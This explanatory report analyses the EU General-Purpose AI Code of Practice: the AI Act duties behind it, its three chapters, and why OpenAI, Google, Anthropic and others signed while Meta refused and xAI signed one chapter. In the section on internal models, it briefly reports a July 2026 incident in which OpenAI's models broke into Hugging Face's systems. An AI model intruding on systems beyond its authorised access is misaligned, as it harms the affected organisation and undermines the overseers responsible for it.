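# Why frontier AI developers sign or refuse government codes of practice

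## What is a government code of practice, and what does signing one commit a developer to?

A government code of practice is a published set of commitments that a public authority sponsors and invites companies to sign. In artificial intelligence, authorities mainly invite the developers of the most capable models, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. Signing is voluntary, and its effect depends a good deal on whether the code is tied to a statute. If it isn't, a company that breaks its commitments risks little more than bad press. Other codes set out one way to meet legal duties that bind the company whether or not it signs.

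The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the EU code) is backed by the AI Act, a law that entered into force on 1 August 2024. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published the code on 10 July 2025. Most large developers signed it, xAI signed one of its three chapters, and Meta refused.

### The duties in the AI Act

Much of the AI Act concerns particular uses of AI, such as in recruitment or medical devices, but a separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models. These are models, such as the language models behind chatbots, that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that companies can build into many products. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model that handles only images or only audio can also qualify if that medium is flexible enough. The Act uses the term "provider" for a company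 that develops a general-purpose model and places it on the EU market.

Developers of models with systemic risk have extra duties. The European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced current models, or from others with an equivalent impact. Advanced capability is hard to define in a statute, so the Act also sets a numerical threshold. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations (a computer's basic arithmetic steps), according to the Commission's questions and answers on the code.

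That number may become outdated. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter assumed that about 5 to 15 providers would carry the extra duties. But they warned that hundreds of models could cross the threshold within a few years and asked the Commission to update it. Their statement appears with the *Safety & Security Chapter*, a copy of the text on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk.

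Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. The current wording, on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, contains four main duties:

- keep technical documentation of the model, including its training, testing and evaluation results, and give it on request to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do;
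- put in place a policy to comply with EU copyright law, and in particular respect the "reservations" by which rightsholders refuse to let others mine their works for data;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training.

Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk. A company that gives away the weights of its largest model must therefore still meet both duties for that model.

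Article 55 of the EU AI Act also requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and ensure cybersecurity.

A company that keeps a model to itself may still have these duties. The European Commission's guidelines extend them to models used in internal processes, where those processes are essential for providing a product or service to others or affect the rights of people in the EU. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may cover models that a company never releases. Andrš was responding to a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's report, the model with the broadest confirmed role was a research model that the company used only internally.

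### How a code fits into the law

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires a copyright policy but leaves open whether that means a paragraph on a website or a compliance department. Codes of practice fill in such details. Under Article 56, the AI Office encourages and facilitates codes that cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55, and it may invite every provider to sign. Negotiators added codes to the Act late, in closed talks at the end of 2023, apparently after the governments of France, Germany and Italy objected to untested rules for large models and proposed a form of self-regulation.

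Under Article 53(4), providers "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Following one has a stronger effect than following a code because it gives a company a presumption of conformity, meaning the regulator starts by assuming that the company complies on the points the standard covers.

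A code brings no such presumption, and for this reason a recital of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, describes codes as having "limited legal effect". The EU code's objectives already included a similar caution, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. The Commission promotes the code on its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* by promising signatories less administrative burden and more legal certainty than they would have by other routes. Both descriptions can be true, because a signatory gets a method of proof that the regulator has accepted in advance, but the regulator can still conclude that the proof falls short.

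Developers could have faced detailed rules even if they had refused to write a code. Article 56 would have allowed the Commission to impose common rules if no code had been ready by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office had found the code inadequate. The EU code came out more than two months after the Act's target date of 2 May 2025, but before the August deadline. The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, then confirmed that it was adequate.

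### What the three chapters contain

The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) counts 40 measures in the final code: 3 on transparency, 5 on copyright, and 32 on safety and security, the chapter that applies to the fewest companies.

The Transparency chapter mainly commits the provider to filling in a Model Documentation Form, on which it records how it built the model, including the computing power and energy used in training. The provider agrees to keep the form up to date and to keep earlier versions for ten years after the model goes on the market. It also agrees to answer requests for further information from companies that build on the model, normally within 14 days.

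The Copyright chapter covers how developers collect training data and what their models produce. Signatories commit to using web crawlers that obey robots.txt, the file where a website's owner lists what crawlers may not copy. They agree not to bypass paywalls or crawl sites that European courts or authorities have recognised as persistent commercial-scale infringers. They also commit to building technical safeguards against outputs that infringe copyright by reproducing training material, and to giving rightsholders a contact point and a complaints procedure. The Future of Life Institute hosts the full text.

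Some of these promises are firmer than others. The robots.txt commitment specifies a technical standard, and an outsider with server logs could check compliance, but the safeguards against infringing outputs need only be "appropriate and proportionate". A company that keeps every promise in the chapter can still lose a copyright case, because the chapter covers only the duty to have a copyright policy, and courts still decide whether the training was lawful.

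The Safety and Security chapter requires a signatory to write a Safety and Security Framework, which sets out how the company assesses and manages systemic risk. The Framework must define tiers of risk and criteria for deciding when a risk is acceptable, with a justification for each. It must also outline the safeguards each tier would require and estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. Signatories must always address four kinds of risk: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

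Before placing a model on the market, the signatory works through a full assessment:

1. It identifies the systemic risks that the model may pose.
2. It analyses each one.
3. It decides whether the risks are acceptable under its own criteria.
4. If they are not, it adds safety or security measures and begins again.

The company runs lighter evaluations throughout the model's life, at trigger points it sets in advance, for instance by the amount of training compute. It must confirm the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model meets the systemic-risk threshold, and at least two weeks before release.

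Further measures cover what a signatory does about the risks it finds. Measure 5.1 calls for safety mitigations that are "appropriate along the entire model lifecycle" (quoted in Future of Life Institute, 2025). Commitment 6 calls for adequate cybersecurity for models and the physical infrastructure that holds them. The signatory also sends the AI Office a Model Report on each model's risks, tests and safeguards, and tracks serious incidents so that it can report them.

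The company has a lot of discretion, because it chooses its own risk tiers and its own definition of acceptable risk. But it must justify those choices in documents that a regulator reads, and the chapter's standard of comparison is the "state of the art", which advances as competitors improve. A company could not leave its Framework unchanged from 2025 and still claim to meet its commitment. How much the commitment constrains a company therefore depends largely on how hard the AI Office presses it on its justifications.

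### What happens when a company signs

To sign, a provider completes a Signatory Form and emails it to the AI Office. The European Commission asks for the signature of someone with authority to bind the company, such as a senior executive. There is no deadline, although the Commission asked existing providers to sign before 1 August 2025, the day before the duties began. The European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) describes a signature as a signal of "intent to adhere", which is a weaker commitment than a contract.

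A company can sign individual chapters of the code. If it leaves one out, it must prove compliance on that subject without relying on the code, as xAI must for transparency and copyright. A company can also commit to more than the law requires. A provider with no systemic-risk model and no plans for one may sign the Safety and Security chapter if it specifies which of its models the chapter will cover.

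After that, the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether the signatory is adhering to the code. In practice, it can compare the signatory's conduct with the signatory's own documents. Under Article 56, the AI Office also aims to ensure that participants report regularly on what they have implemented and the results. The AI Office chairs a Signatory Taskforce, where signatories meet, that is meant to keep the code's application consistent across companies.

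The European Commission's *Article 101* page lists four grounds on which the Commission can fine a model provider: infringing the Act, failing to answer a request for information or answering it misleadingly, failing to carry out a measure the Commission has requested, and withholding access to a model for evaluation. Breaking a promise in the code is not on the list, so a signatory that drops a promised measure risks a fine only if its conduct also falls under one of those grounds.

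That will often be the case, since the code's measures track the Act's duties, but the Commission would have to show it. The signature also matters when the Commission sets a fine, because it must take account of commitments made in codes of practice. Article 101 does not specify whether those commitments should raise or lower the fine. A company that honoured its commitments would probably pay less, and one that signed and then ignored them might pay more than one that never signed.

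Signatories also received a one-year grace period from 2 August 2025. The Commission undertook to treat a signatory that had not yet implemented everything by then as acting in good faith during that year, and to help it comply fully. The Commission's pages differ slightly on how far this went. The questions and answers on the code say that the AI Office "will not" consider such a company to have broken its commitments, or reproach it for violating the Act. The guidance on signing says only that it "will not necessarily" do so, and a cautious lawyer would have relied on this weaker version. The guidance gives cybersecurity measures as its example of work that takes time.

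A signatory may withdraw at any time. It can then no longer rely on the code, but its duties under the Act do not change. A signature also does not carry over automatically to later versions. The AI Office will review the code at least every two years and invite signatories to sign any updated text, so a company that is content with the 2025 code can decline its successor.

### What a company that does not sign must do

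A company that doesn't sign the code has the same duties under Articles 53 and 55 of the EU AI Act and faces the same fines, but it has to prove compliance differently. Article 53(4) requires it to show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses.

Under the Commission's guidance, a company that refuses to sign must report the measures it has taken to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act. The guidance suggests a gap analysis, which compares the company's measures with those in the code and explains the differences. This is slightly odd, because a company that refused the code over its contents may then have to explain its own practices measure by measure against it. The gap analysis is only an example of what the Commission would accept, and a company could try another form of argument. But the code is the only benchmark the Commission has already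 declared adequate, so a company that refuses to sign is unlikely to avoid it altogether.

Non-signers may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models for testing throughout a model's life. The Commission says this is because it knows less about how they comply. It will typically also want more detail from them, including about changes they make to a model after release.

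### The calendar and the maximum fine

The duties began on 2 August 2025 for any general-purpose model that a provider placed on the market from that day, but the Commission's powers to enforce them began only on 2 August 2026. Until then, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could not use its formal tools, such as demands for information, access to models, or recalls. During that year, the law bound developers whether or not they had signed, but the Commission could not fine them.

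Developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025. These models include OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the safety chapter's drafters named in July 2025 as their three examples of the most advanced models in Europe.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. The 3 per cent limit applies when turnover exceeds EUR 500 million, so a provider with a turnover of EUR 50 billion could face a fine of up to EUR 1.5 billion. The infringement has to be intentional or negligent, and the provider has a right to be heard before the Commission decides. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

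### What the 2026 amending law changed

The EU amended the AI Act just before these enforcement powers began. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, gave its final approval on 29 June 2026, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported. The amendment delays the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but it leaves the rules for general-purpose models in Articles 53, 55 and 101, and their dates, unchanged.

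The amending law changed Article 56. The European Parliament and Council removed the Commission's power to approve a code by an implementing act, a binding decision with its own formal procedure, reasoning that a code with so little legal effect does not need one. The Commission now assesses whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion, and publishes the result. This changes little for signatories of the EU code, since the Commission and the Board had already found that code adequate. Article 53(4) still refers to an "approved" code, but under a recital in the amending law, providers should be able to rely on codes that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

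A larger change is that the AI Office is now the sole supervisor, with some exceptions, of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and of AI systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. It can inspect premises, make a company's proposed remedies binding, and impose periodic penalties. A developer that sells both a model and a chatbot will therefore often answer to the same office for both, but the EU code helps it only with the model.

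The amending law also requires that the AI Office have adequate resources, but it sets no figure. The safety chapter's drafters had asked for 100 people in the AI safety unit and 200 across the whole team implementing the Act. Staffing matters because so much of the code consists of documents that somebody has to read critically.

### Other kinds of instrument

The European Commission has also sponsored a code on marking and labelling AI-generated content, which rests on Article 50 of the Act. As with the code discussed above, the Commission requires a company that does not sign to demonstrate compliance through other means, but here market surveillance authorities judge whether those means are adequate.

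Most of the documents that governments have asked AI developers to sign have no law behind them, and a document's title doesn't reliably show whether it does. Canada's 2023 code of conduct for advanced generative AI, for example, is a voluntary pledge. Developers also sign agreements to work with a particular government testing body, whose officials examine a model, sometimes before its release. The public usually sees only an outline of the terms.

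| Type of instrument | What stands behind the signature | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Law-backed code | Statutory duties that apply to signers and non-signers alike, with fines for breaching them | The EU code (2025) |
| Voluntary pledge | The company's public word | The commitments that leading AI companies made to the White House in July 2023 |
| Private testing agreement | Terms negotiated between one company and one agency | The US AI Safety Institute's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic (August 2024) |

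## Who signed the EU code, who refused, and what reasons did they give?

By 1 August 2025, three weeks after the European Commission published the EU code, six large Western developers had signed all of it: OpenAI, Mistral, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Google. xAI signed one chapter and Meta refused. Google and xAI made criticisms similar to Meta's, so a company's stated objections don't reliably predict whether it signed.

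| Date in 2025 | Company | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Within days of 10 July | OpenAI | Will sign if the AI Board approves the text |
| By 18 July | Mistral | Will sign |
| 18 July | Meta | Will not sign |
| Mid-July | Microsoft | Will probably sign |
| Later in July | Anthropic | Intends to sign |
| 30 July | Google | Will sign, with reservations |
| 31 July | xAI | Will sign the Safety and Security chapter only |
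| 1 August | Amazon | Appears on the Commission's first list |

### What the signers said

A day after the code was published, Meta and Google had not decided whether to sign and OpenAI was still studying the text, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models*. CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, had already complained that the code was disproportionate. Two of those three companies signed it within the month.

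OpenAI was the first large American developer to commit. It announced in *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* that it intended to sign if the AI Board approved the current version, a condition that protected it from late changes to the text. Most of the statement is about business. OpenAI used it to launch a European sales and investment campaign, offering data centres, classroom software and national start-up funds, and remarked that regulation had too often taken "the limelight" in Europe. It also asked for compliance to be as simple as possible for smaller European firms.

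OpenAI presented the code as a continuation of its own safety work. It said that signing reinforced measures it had "pioneered": the Preparedness Framework, its protocol for assessing dangerous capabilities, which it published in 2023 and updated in April 2025; the system cards that accompany its major releases; and a network of outside testers. OpenAI slightly overstates its record by calling itself a signatory of the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which was signed by governments, not companies. The statement is still evidence that OpenAI expected to change little, because it describes the code as a record of the company's existing practice.

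Mistral, the French developer, had also said by 18 July that it would sign. The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty* notes that Mistral had recently joined other European companies in asking the EU to delay the AI Act for two years, and that the Commission declined. Mistral evidently chose to sign the code once it was clear that the law would arrive on time, but it doesn't seem to have given detailed reasons.

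Microsoft was cautious at first. Its president, Brad Smith, told Reuters in an interview carried by Business Reporter, "I think it's likely we will sign. We need to read the documents." He said Microsoft wanted to find a way to be supportive and welcomed the AI Office's direct engagement with industry. These reasons concern Microsoft's relationship with the regulator and have little to do with the code's contents. Amazon appears to have published no reasons for its decision.

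Anthropic, which had taken no public position when Meta refused, issued the warmest statement and named no measure it disliked. It said the code advanced transparency, safety and accountability, values it had "long championed". It also said the code's Safety and Security Frameworks built on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company will apply as its models become more capable. Like OpenAI, Anthropic was endorsing a requirement that resembled something it already had.

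Anthropic asked for flexibility, pointing out that it had revised its own policy several times in nearly two years, most recently to clarify which attackers one of its security standards covers. The argument is reasonable, since methods for assessing these risks are immature. But a company can also use revisions to narrow its promises, and Anthropic would benefit from a lenient reading of the code as much as any other signatory.

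### Google's reservations

Google waited until 30 July, two days before the Commission published its list of signatories, to announce that it would sign. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, the company said it was signing in the hope that the code, "as applied", would give Europeans quick access to good AI tools. It acknowledged that the final text was closer to Europe's economic goals than the first draft. It also warned that rules departing from EU copyright law, delays to approvals, or demands that would reveal trade secrets could chill the development and use of AI in Europe.

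Google didn't tie these worries to particular measures, and some are better founded than others. The copyright complaint has some basis in the text, since the Copyright chapter contains commitments that the Act doesn't spell out, such as a complaints procedure for rightsholders.

Google's complaint about approvals is harder to match to a requirement in the code, because a developer doesn't need the AI Office's approval to release a model. Google was probably referring to the work it must finish before release, including completing a full risk assessment and confirming its Framework at least two weeks ahead. For a company that releases new models every few months, two weeks is a real burden, though not an enormous one.

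As for trade secrets, signatories give the AI Office a good deal of confidential material, especially in the Model Report. But the document most exposed to competitors is the public summary of training content, which the Act requires from every provider, whether or not it signs the code.

Google accepted the text but, by saying "as applied", kept its right to argue about what the text means. It also promised to work with the AI Office to keep the code "proportionate". A company that expects to dispute how a rule is interpreted has some reason to join the group that discusses it.

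The US administration explained the signatures differently, accusing the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. Meta, one of the largest American companies, refused to sign and kept its access to the market, which counts against the claim that companies were forced. It is more plausible that the Commission pressured them, because it had told companies that non-signers could expect more requests for information.

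### Meta's refusal

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced on LinkedIn on 18 July that Meta would not sign the code. "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI," he wrote, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won't Sign EU's AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025). His reasons were that the code introduced "a number of legal uncertainties for model developers" and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act".

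Kaplan also cited a letter in which 44 large European companies, including Bosch, Siemens, SAP and Airbus, asked the Commission to "Stop the Clock", according to the longer text that TipRanks reproduced. He said Meta shared their concern that over-reach would "throttle" the development of frontier models in Europe, as Kroet reported in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*. The letter is weak support for refusing the code, because the companies were complaining about the law's timetable, and Mistral signed the code even though it also wanted a delay.

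The published parts of the statement do not identify any measure that Meta considered uncertain or excessive. To test the two grounds, readers have to look in the code for the measures Meta most likely meant.

### Does the code create legal uncertainty?

Kaplan's first reason had some merit in July 2025. The code came out before two companion documents, the Commission's guidelines on key terms in the Act and the template for the public summary of training data. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) noted that uncertainty remained for this reason, and warned that the code was "not a 'safe harbour'". The Commission published its guidelines on the same day that Kaplan announced the refusal, so Meta had hardly any time to consider them, if it did so at all.

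Signing also gives a company less protection than it might like, because the code provides no presumption of conformity, as another law firm, Mishcon de Reya, pointed out. Several of the measures are also loosely worded, so two competent lawyers could disagree about what counts as an "appropriate and proportionate" safeguard against infringing outputs.

But a company that refuses the code faces these problems in a worse form, so one that cared only about legal certainty would sign. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #59* traced the ambiguity to the Act, which requires developers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" without specifying how. The code supplies a method that the regulator has agreed to accept as a starting point. Meta has the same vague duty without an agreed method, and the Commission suggests that non-signers compare their measures with the code anyway.

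Kaplan's claim that the code *introduces* uncertainties is accurate in a narrower sense. Signing creates a second text, besides the Act, against which others can judge a company, and nobody yet knows how much it will matter. A company's commitments under the code could raise or lower a fine. A rightsholder suing over a chatbot's output might also cite the developer's public promise to prevent such outputs, and a court may or may not give that promise any weight. Only signatories run these risks, which are fairly small compared with the uncertainty in the Act.

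### Does the code go beyond the AI Act?

The code's stated purpose, as quoted by the law firm Paul, Weiss, is to help providers meet their obligations "without creating new ones, extending existing ones, or imposing additional burdens". This is the sponsors' own description, so it can't settle whether the code goes beyond the AI Act. Comparing the code with the Act is more informative.

| Subject | Duty in the Act | Detail in the code |
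|---|---|---|
| Companies that build on the model | Give them enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do | Answer their further requests, normally within 14 days |
| Copyright | Have a policy to comply with EU copyright law, and respect rightsholders' reservations | Avoid persistently infringing sites, build safeguards against infringing outputs, and run a complaints procedure |
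| Systemic risk | Evaluate the model, and assess and mitigate systemic risks | Define tiers of risk, always address four named risks, and estimate when a future model will exceed the highest tier reached so far |

Every item in the right-hand column is more specific than the duty beside it, but that alone is little evidence that the code goes beyond the Act. Article 56 provides for codes because the Act states duties in general terms, and explaining how to meet a duty takes more detail than stating it. The Act doesn't mention a 14-day limit, for example, but a duty to inform customers would be of little use if a developer could take a year to answer them. To show that a measure exceeds the Act's scope, Meta would need to show that it serves a purpose the Act doesn't have.

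Most of the safety chapter easily passes that test. A company can hardly "assess and mitigate" a risk unless it has decided how much risk is acceptable, and the tiers serve that purpose. The estimate about future models is more doubtful, because Article 55 imposes duties on providers of models with systemic risk, and the estimate concerns a model that may not exist yet. A defender of the code would reply that safeguards take months to build and a company has to know when it will need them. That is a good reason for the measure, but a lawyer could still fairly say that the Act doesn't require it.

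Meta's case is strongest on copyright. Article 53 requires a policy, and its wording emphasizes the reservations rightsholders use to keep their works out of training data. It does not mention a model's outputs. But a model that reproduces a protected novel may well infringe copyright, so a "policy to comply" that ignored outputs would be clearly incomplete. The complaints procedure has less support in the Article's wording, though it is also one of the easier commitments in the chapter to meet.

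The code goes somewhat further than the Act's wording in a few places, but "far beyond" is an exaggeration, at least for any measure that Meta or its allies have publicly identified.

There is also reason to doubt that these measures explain the refusal. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI model providers told they can opt out*, reported that the Commission confirmed on 17 July, the day before Kaplan's post, that companies could sign some chapters and leave out others. A company that objected only to the copyright measures could have left out that chapter. MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025) noted that Meta refused the whole code even after learning that it could sign part of it.

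Meta must therefore have objected to something in all three chapters, or to the whole undertaking. Kaplan's earlier remarks suggest the latter. Agence Europe reported that he called the code "unworkable and infeasible" at a Meta event in Brussels on 4 February 2025. The code was still a draft then, and Google said it later improved, but Meta's conclusion did not change. Meta seems to have objected to European AI regulation in general, and refusing to sign was a way to say so publicly, even though Meta still had all its duties under the Act.

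The Commission responded to Meta by repeating its terms. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, called the code "a voluntary tool, but a solid benchmark" and said that companies that chose other means might face more scrutiny, according to AINews.

### The objection about open models

In the same February remarks, Kaplan complained that the code would put "unnecessary hurdles" in front of "Western open-source AI models". At the time, Meta was the best-known Western company to give away the weights of its large models, the trained parameters that let anyone run and modify them. This objection is more concrete than the two in the July statement.

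A developer of open models could sign the code's safety chapter in good faith and still find some of its commitments nearly impossible to keep. Signatories commit to apply suitable mitigations throughout a model's life, run further evaluations at set points, and track serious incidents. A company that sells access to a model through its own servers can watch how people use it, add safeguards, or switch it off. Once a company has published the weights, it can do none of these things to copies that others run.

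But most of the hurdle comes from the Act, whose exemption for open-source models doesn't cover those with systemic risk. AINews estimates that Llama 4, Meta's main open model in 2025, took 5 × 10^25 operations to train, five times the threshold in the Act. Meta would have had to assess and mitigate that model's risks with or without a code. Mistral signed the code even though it also publishes the weights of many of its models.

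The objection has since weakened because Meta has become less open. Meta released the first of its newer Muse models in April 2026 without public weights. By September it planned to release the weights of a later version, Muse Spark 1.2, but had not decided about version 1.3, according to *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). In October Meta released Muse Wonder, its most capable model so far, and again left open whether it would release the weights.

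*Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026) treats Meta's obligations under the Act as depending on whether it publishes the model's weights. This is true only for models without systemic risk. Constantin's September article explains that the exemption for open-weight models does not cover frontier models, and Meta says that Muse Wonder matches ChatGPT and Claude on coding and professional work. If Meta is right, publishing the weights will probably not reduce its paperwork.

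### What xAI left itself to prove

xAI had the same choice of chapters as Meta and used it. On 31 July it announced that it supported AI safety and would sign the Safety and Security chapter. It called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach" and said that other parts of the Act and the code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation", in a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Reuters asked whether xAI planned to sign the other two chapters and got no reply, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*.

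xAI accepted 32 of the code's 40 measures, by the European Parliamentary Research Service's count. It still needs its own evidence that its technical documentation is complete, that companies building on its Grok models get the information they need, and that it has a working policy on EU copyright law.

The fourth duty in Article 53, publishing a summary of training content, is the same for everyone. The Commission has a separate template for it, so signing the other chapters would not have fulfilled it.

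xAI could document its models by filling in the code's own Model Documentation Form without signing the chapter, or by keeping equivalent records and explaining how they correspond to the form. Copyright will take more work. If xAI's crawlers obey robots.txt, it can show this in much the same way as a signatory. If they don't, it has to persuade the AI Office that another method respects rights reservations equally well. xAI may also face extra requests for information on both subjects, which the European Commission has warned non-signers about.

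xAI's objection to the Copyright chapter is easy to understand, and Google's statement shows that it was not alone. Its rejection of the Transparency chapter is more puzzling. That chapter consists mostly of a form. The safety chapter obliges xAI to send the AI Office a far more revealing document, the Model Report, so a wish for secrecy can't easily explain the choice. xAI has not said which transparency requirement it thinks would harm innovation.

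### The absence of Chinese developers

TechInformed wrote in August 2025 that most of the world's biggest AI companies had "bitten the bullet" and signed the code despite their misgivings. That was a fair description of the Western companies, but DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu were not on the first list of signatories or any later version up to September 2026.

None of the three appears to have given a public reason. They did not have to, since a company can decline the code by doing nothing. The Act still applies to them if they place general-purpose models on the EU market. They may have declined because they do little business in Europe or doubt that Brussels could enforce a fine in China, but these are guesses.

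This makes the companies outside the code hard to study as a group. Meta considered the code and publicly rejected it, but the Chinese developers may have rejected it, ignored it, or followed advice that signing wasn't worth the trouble. Lessons from Meta's refusal may therefore not apply to them.

### How the list of signatories changed

The European Commission announced the first signatories on 1 August 2025. On 4 August, its page listed 26 names, with xAI in a separate note below. Besides the six large developers, the list included established software companies such as IBM and ServiceNow, smaller model developers such as Aleph Alpha and Cohere, and some little-known firms.

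The list later grew to 28. The German image-model developer Black Forest Labs, the French software company LINAGORA and a firm called re-inventa joined. Re-AuditIA disappeared from the list. By 1 August 2026 the European Commission's page was down to 21 names, and the September 2026 version has the same 21.

| Change between August 2025 and September 2026 | Names |
|---|---|
| On the first list, no longer listed | Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, Re-AuditIA, Virtuo Turing |
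| Added and still listed | AI Studio Delta, Black Forest Labs, LINAGORA |
| Added and later removed | re-inventa |

Neither the Commission nor the firms seem to have explained the departures. The rules allow for several explanations. A signatory may withdraw at any time. The Commission also lets "potential future" providers sign, so a firm with no general-purpose model could have joined in 2025 and dropped out when its plans changed. The Commission publishes a signature only if the signatory agrees, so a firm could also disappear from the list while remaining a signatory.

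None of the nine former signatories is a well-known developer of large models, and some of their names suggest consultancies. Most likely, many of them had no model to which the code could apply, and either they withdrew or the Commission removed them. They were gone by the day before the Commission's enforcement powers began, which fits this explanation, but they could have left at any point in the preceding months.

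The list can also omit a company that says it signed. AMD (2025) announced on 20 August 2025 that its Finnish subsidiary, AMD Silo AI, had signed the code, and presented the signature as part of its general commitment to follow EU law. AMD Silo AI isn't on the August 2025 list, the list of 28, or either of the 2026 versions. It may not have consented to publication, or the Commission may never have confirmed the signature.

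The list of signatories has changed much less for the largest developers. OpenAI, Mistral, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Google appear on every version, and xAI is still listed for one chapter. Meta had not signed the code by September 2026, although that July it signed part of a separate code on AI-generated content, which the European Commission also sponsors.

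## What does a developer gain and lose by signing the EU code?

Meta has the same duties under the AI Act as OpenAI or Google, and signing the EU code would not change them. Signing changes how a company proves that it complies, how much it tells the regulator, and what outsiders can later hold against it.

### What signing offers

The main attraction is predictable supervision. The European Commission checks a signatory against the code, so the company knows roughly what questions it will have to answer. *GPAI Code of Practice* (Muller and Teilhard De Chardin) lists fewer audits, less friction with the regulator and easier information requests as potential benefits. *The GPAI Code of Practice* (Gasiola, 2025) describes another in the code's Transparency chapter, which requires national authorities to request information about a model through the AI Office, state their legal basis and ask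 only for what is strictly necessary. A company that sells in 27 countries would much rather deal with one office, although the Act already contains some of these limits and a non-signer could invoke them too.

The Commission also promises signatories less paperwork, which is true only in comparison with companies that don't sign. The law firm Heuking (2025) reported complaints that the code demanded extensive documentation, lacked technical clarity and would be hard on smaller companies. But a company that doesn't sign has to produce similar documents and also explain why they are sufficient. How much work signing saves depends mostly on how closely the company's existing practice resembles the code.

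Signing may also reduce a fine. Article 101 doesn't specify whether a company's commitments should raise or lower the amount, but the European Commission has since mentioned only lowering it. Its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), reproduced by PPC Land (2025), state that commitments under the code may count as a mitigating factor, "depending on the specific circumstances". This applies only to commitments that the company has implemented, so signing alone doesn't reduce a fine. Bertuzzi reported in August 2025 that signatories could expect smaller fines, which is reasonable, but the Commission hasn't promised it.

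The guidelines also mention increased trust from the Commission and "other stakeholders". European companies that build products on a model are probably the most commercially important of these stakeholders, because they have their own legal duties and want a supplier that won't cause them legal trouble. Signatories also get a seat in the group that discusses how to apply the code, which could become valuable because so many of the measures depend on the interpretation of words like "appropriate".

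### What signing costs

Some of the code's measures are stricter than the Act, most clearly those on outside evaluation. Martin Ebers objected in *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) that the third draft required developers to obtain external risk assessments before release, whereas the Act calls only for model evaluations with adversarial testing. The final code keeps a version of this requirement. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), signatories must undergo independent external evaluations, including monitoring after release, at least where they can find qualified assessors.

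Ebers's objection is stronger than anything in Meta's published statement because Ebers identifies a measure and the Article it exceeds. Ebers was arguing about the limits of the Commission's powers and had already set aside whether the measures were reasonable. A defender of the code could correctly reply that a company's tests of its own model are weak evidence, but that would not answer the objection.

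Signatories must also disclose a lot to the regulator. Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* notes that the information a signatory documents serves as evidence of compliance. The same documents could also reveal a breach. Refusing to sign does not avoid all of this disclosure, because the AI Office expects every provider of a model with systemic risk to report proactively, whether or not it signs, according to the guidelines at PPC Land.

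A signatory also has less room to argue for its own reading of the law. A company that thinks the duty to have a copyright policy doesn't cover a model's outputs can say so if it takes the alternative route. A signatory would find that argument awkward to make, because it has promised safeguards against infringing outputs. It could withdraw from the code first, but the AI Office would certainly notice. Mishcon de Reya also saw signs that the code might later inspire binding rules. A company that wants lighter regulation may not want to help show that stricter rules are workable.

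Finally, rightsholders might cite the commitments in court, and the complaints procedure could strengthen their case. If a music publisher complained in March that a chatbot was reproducing its lyrics, and the chatbot was still reproducing them in June, the publisher would have dated proof that the developer knew.

None of this would decide the case, and evidence of a working copyright policy might help the developer. The effect is also hard to predict. Crowell & Moring describe the overlap between the Act and copyright law as complex, partly because copyright is still essentially national law.

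A developer that refuses to sign still has some of this exposure. If it writes a gap analysis, that document lists, in the company's own words, where its practice differs from the code. The Commission keeps such material confidential, but a court might order the company to hand over its own copy.

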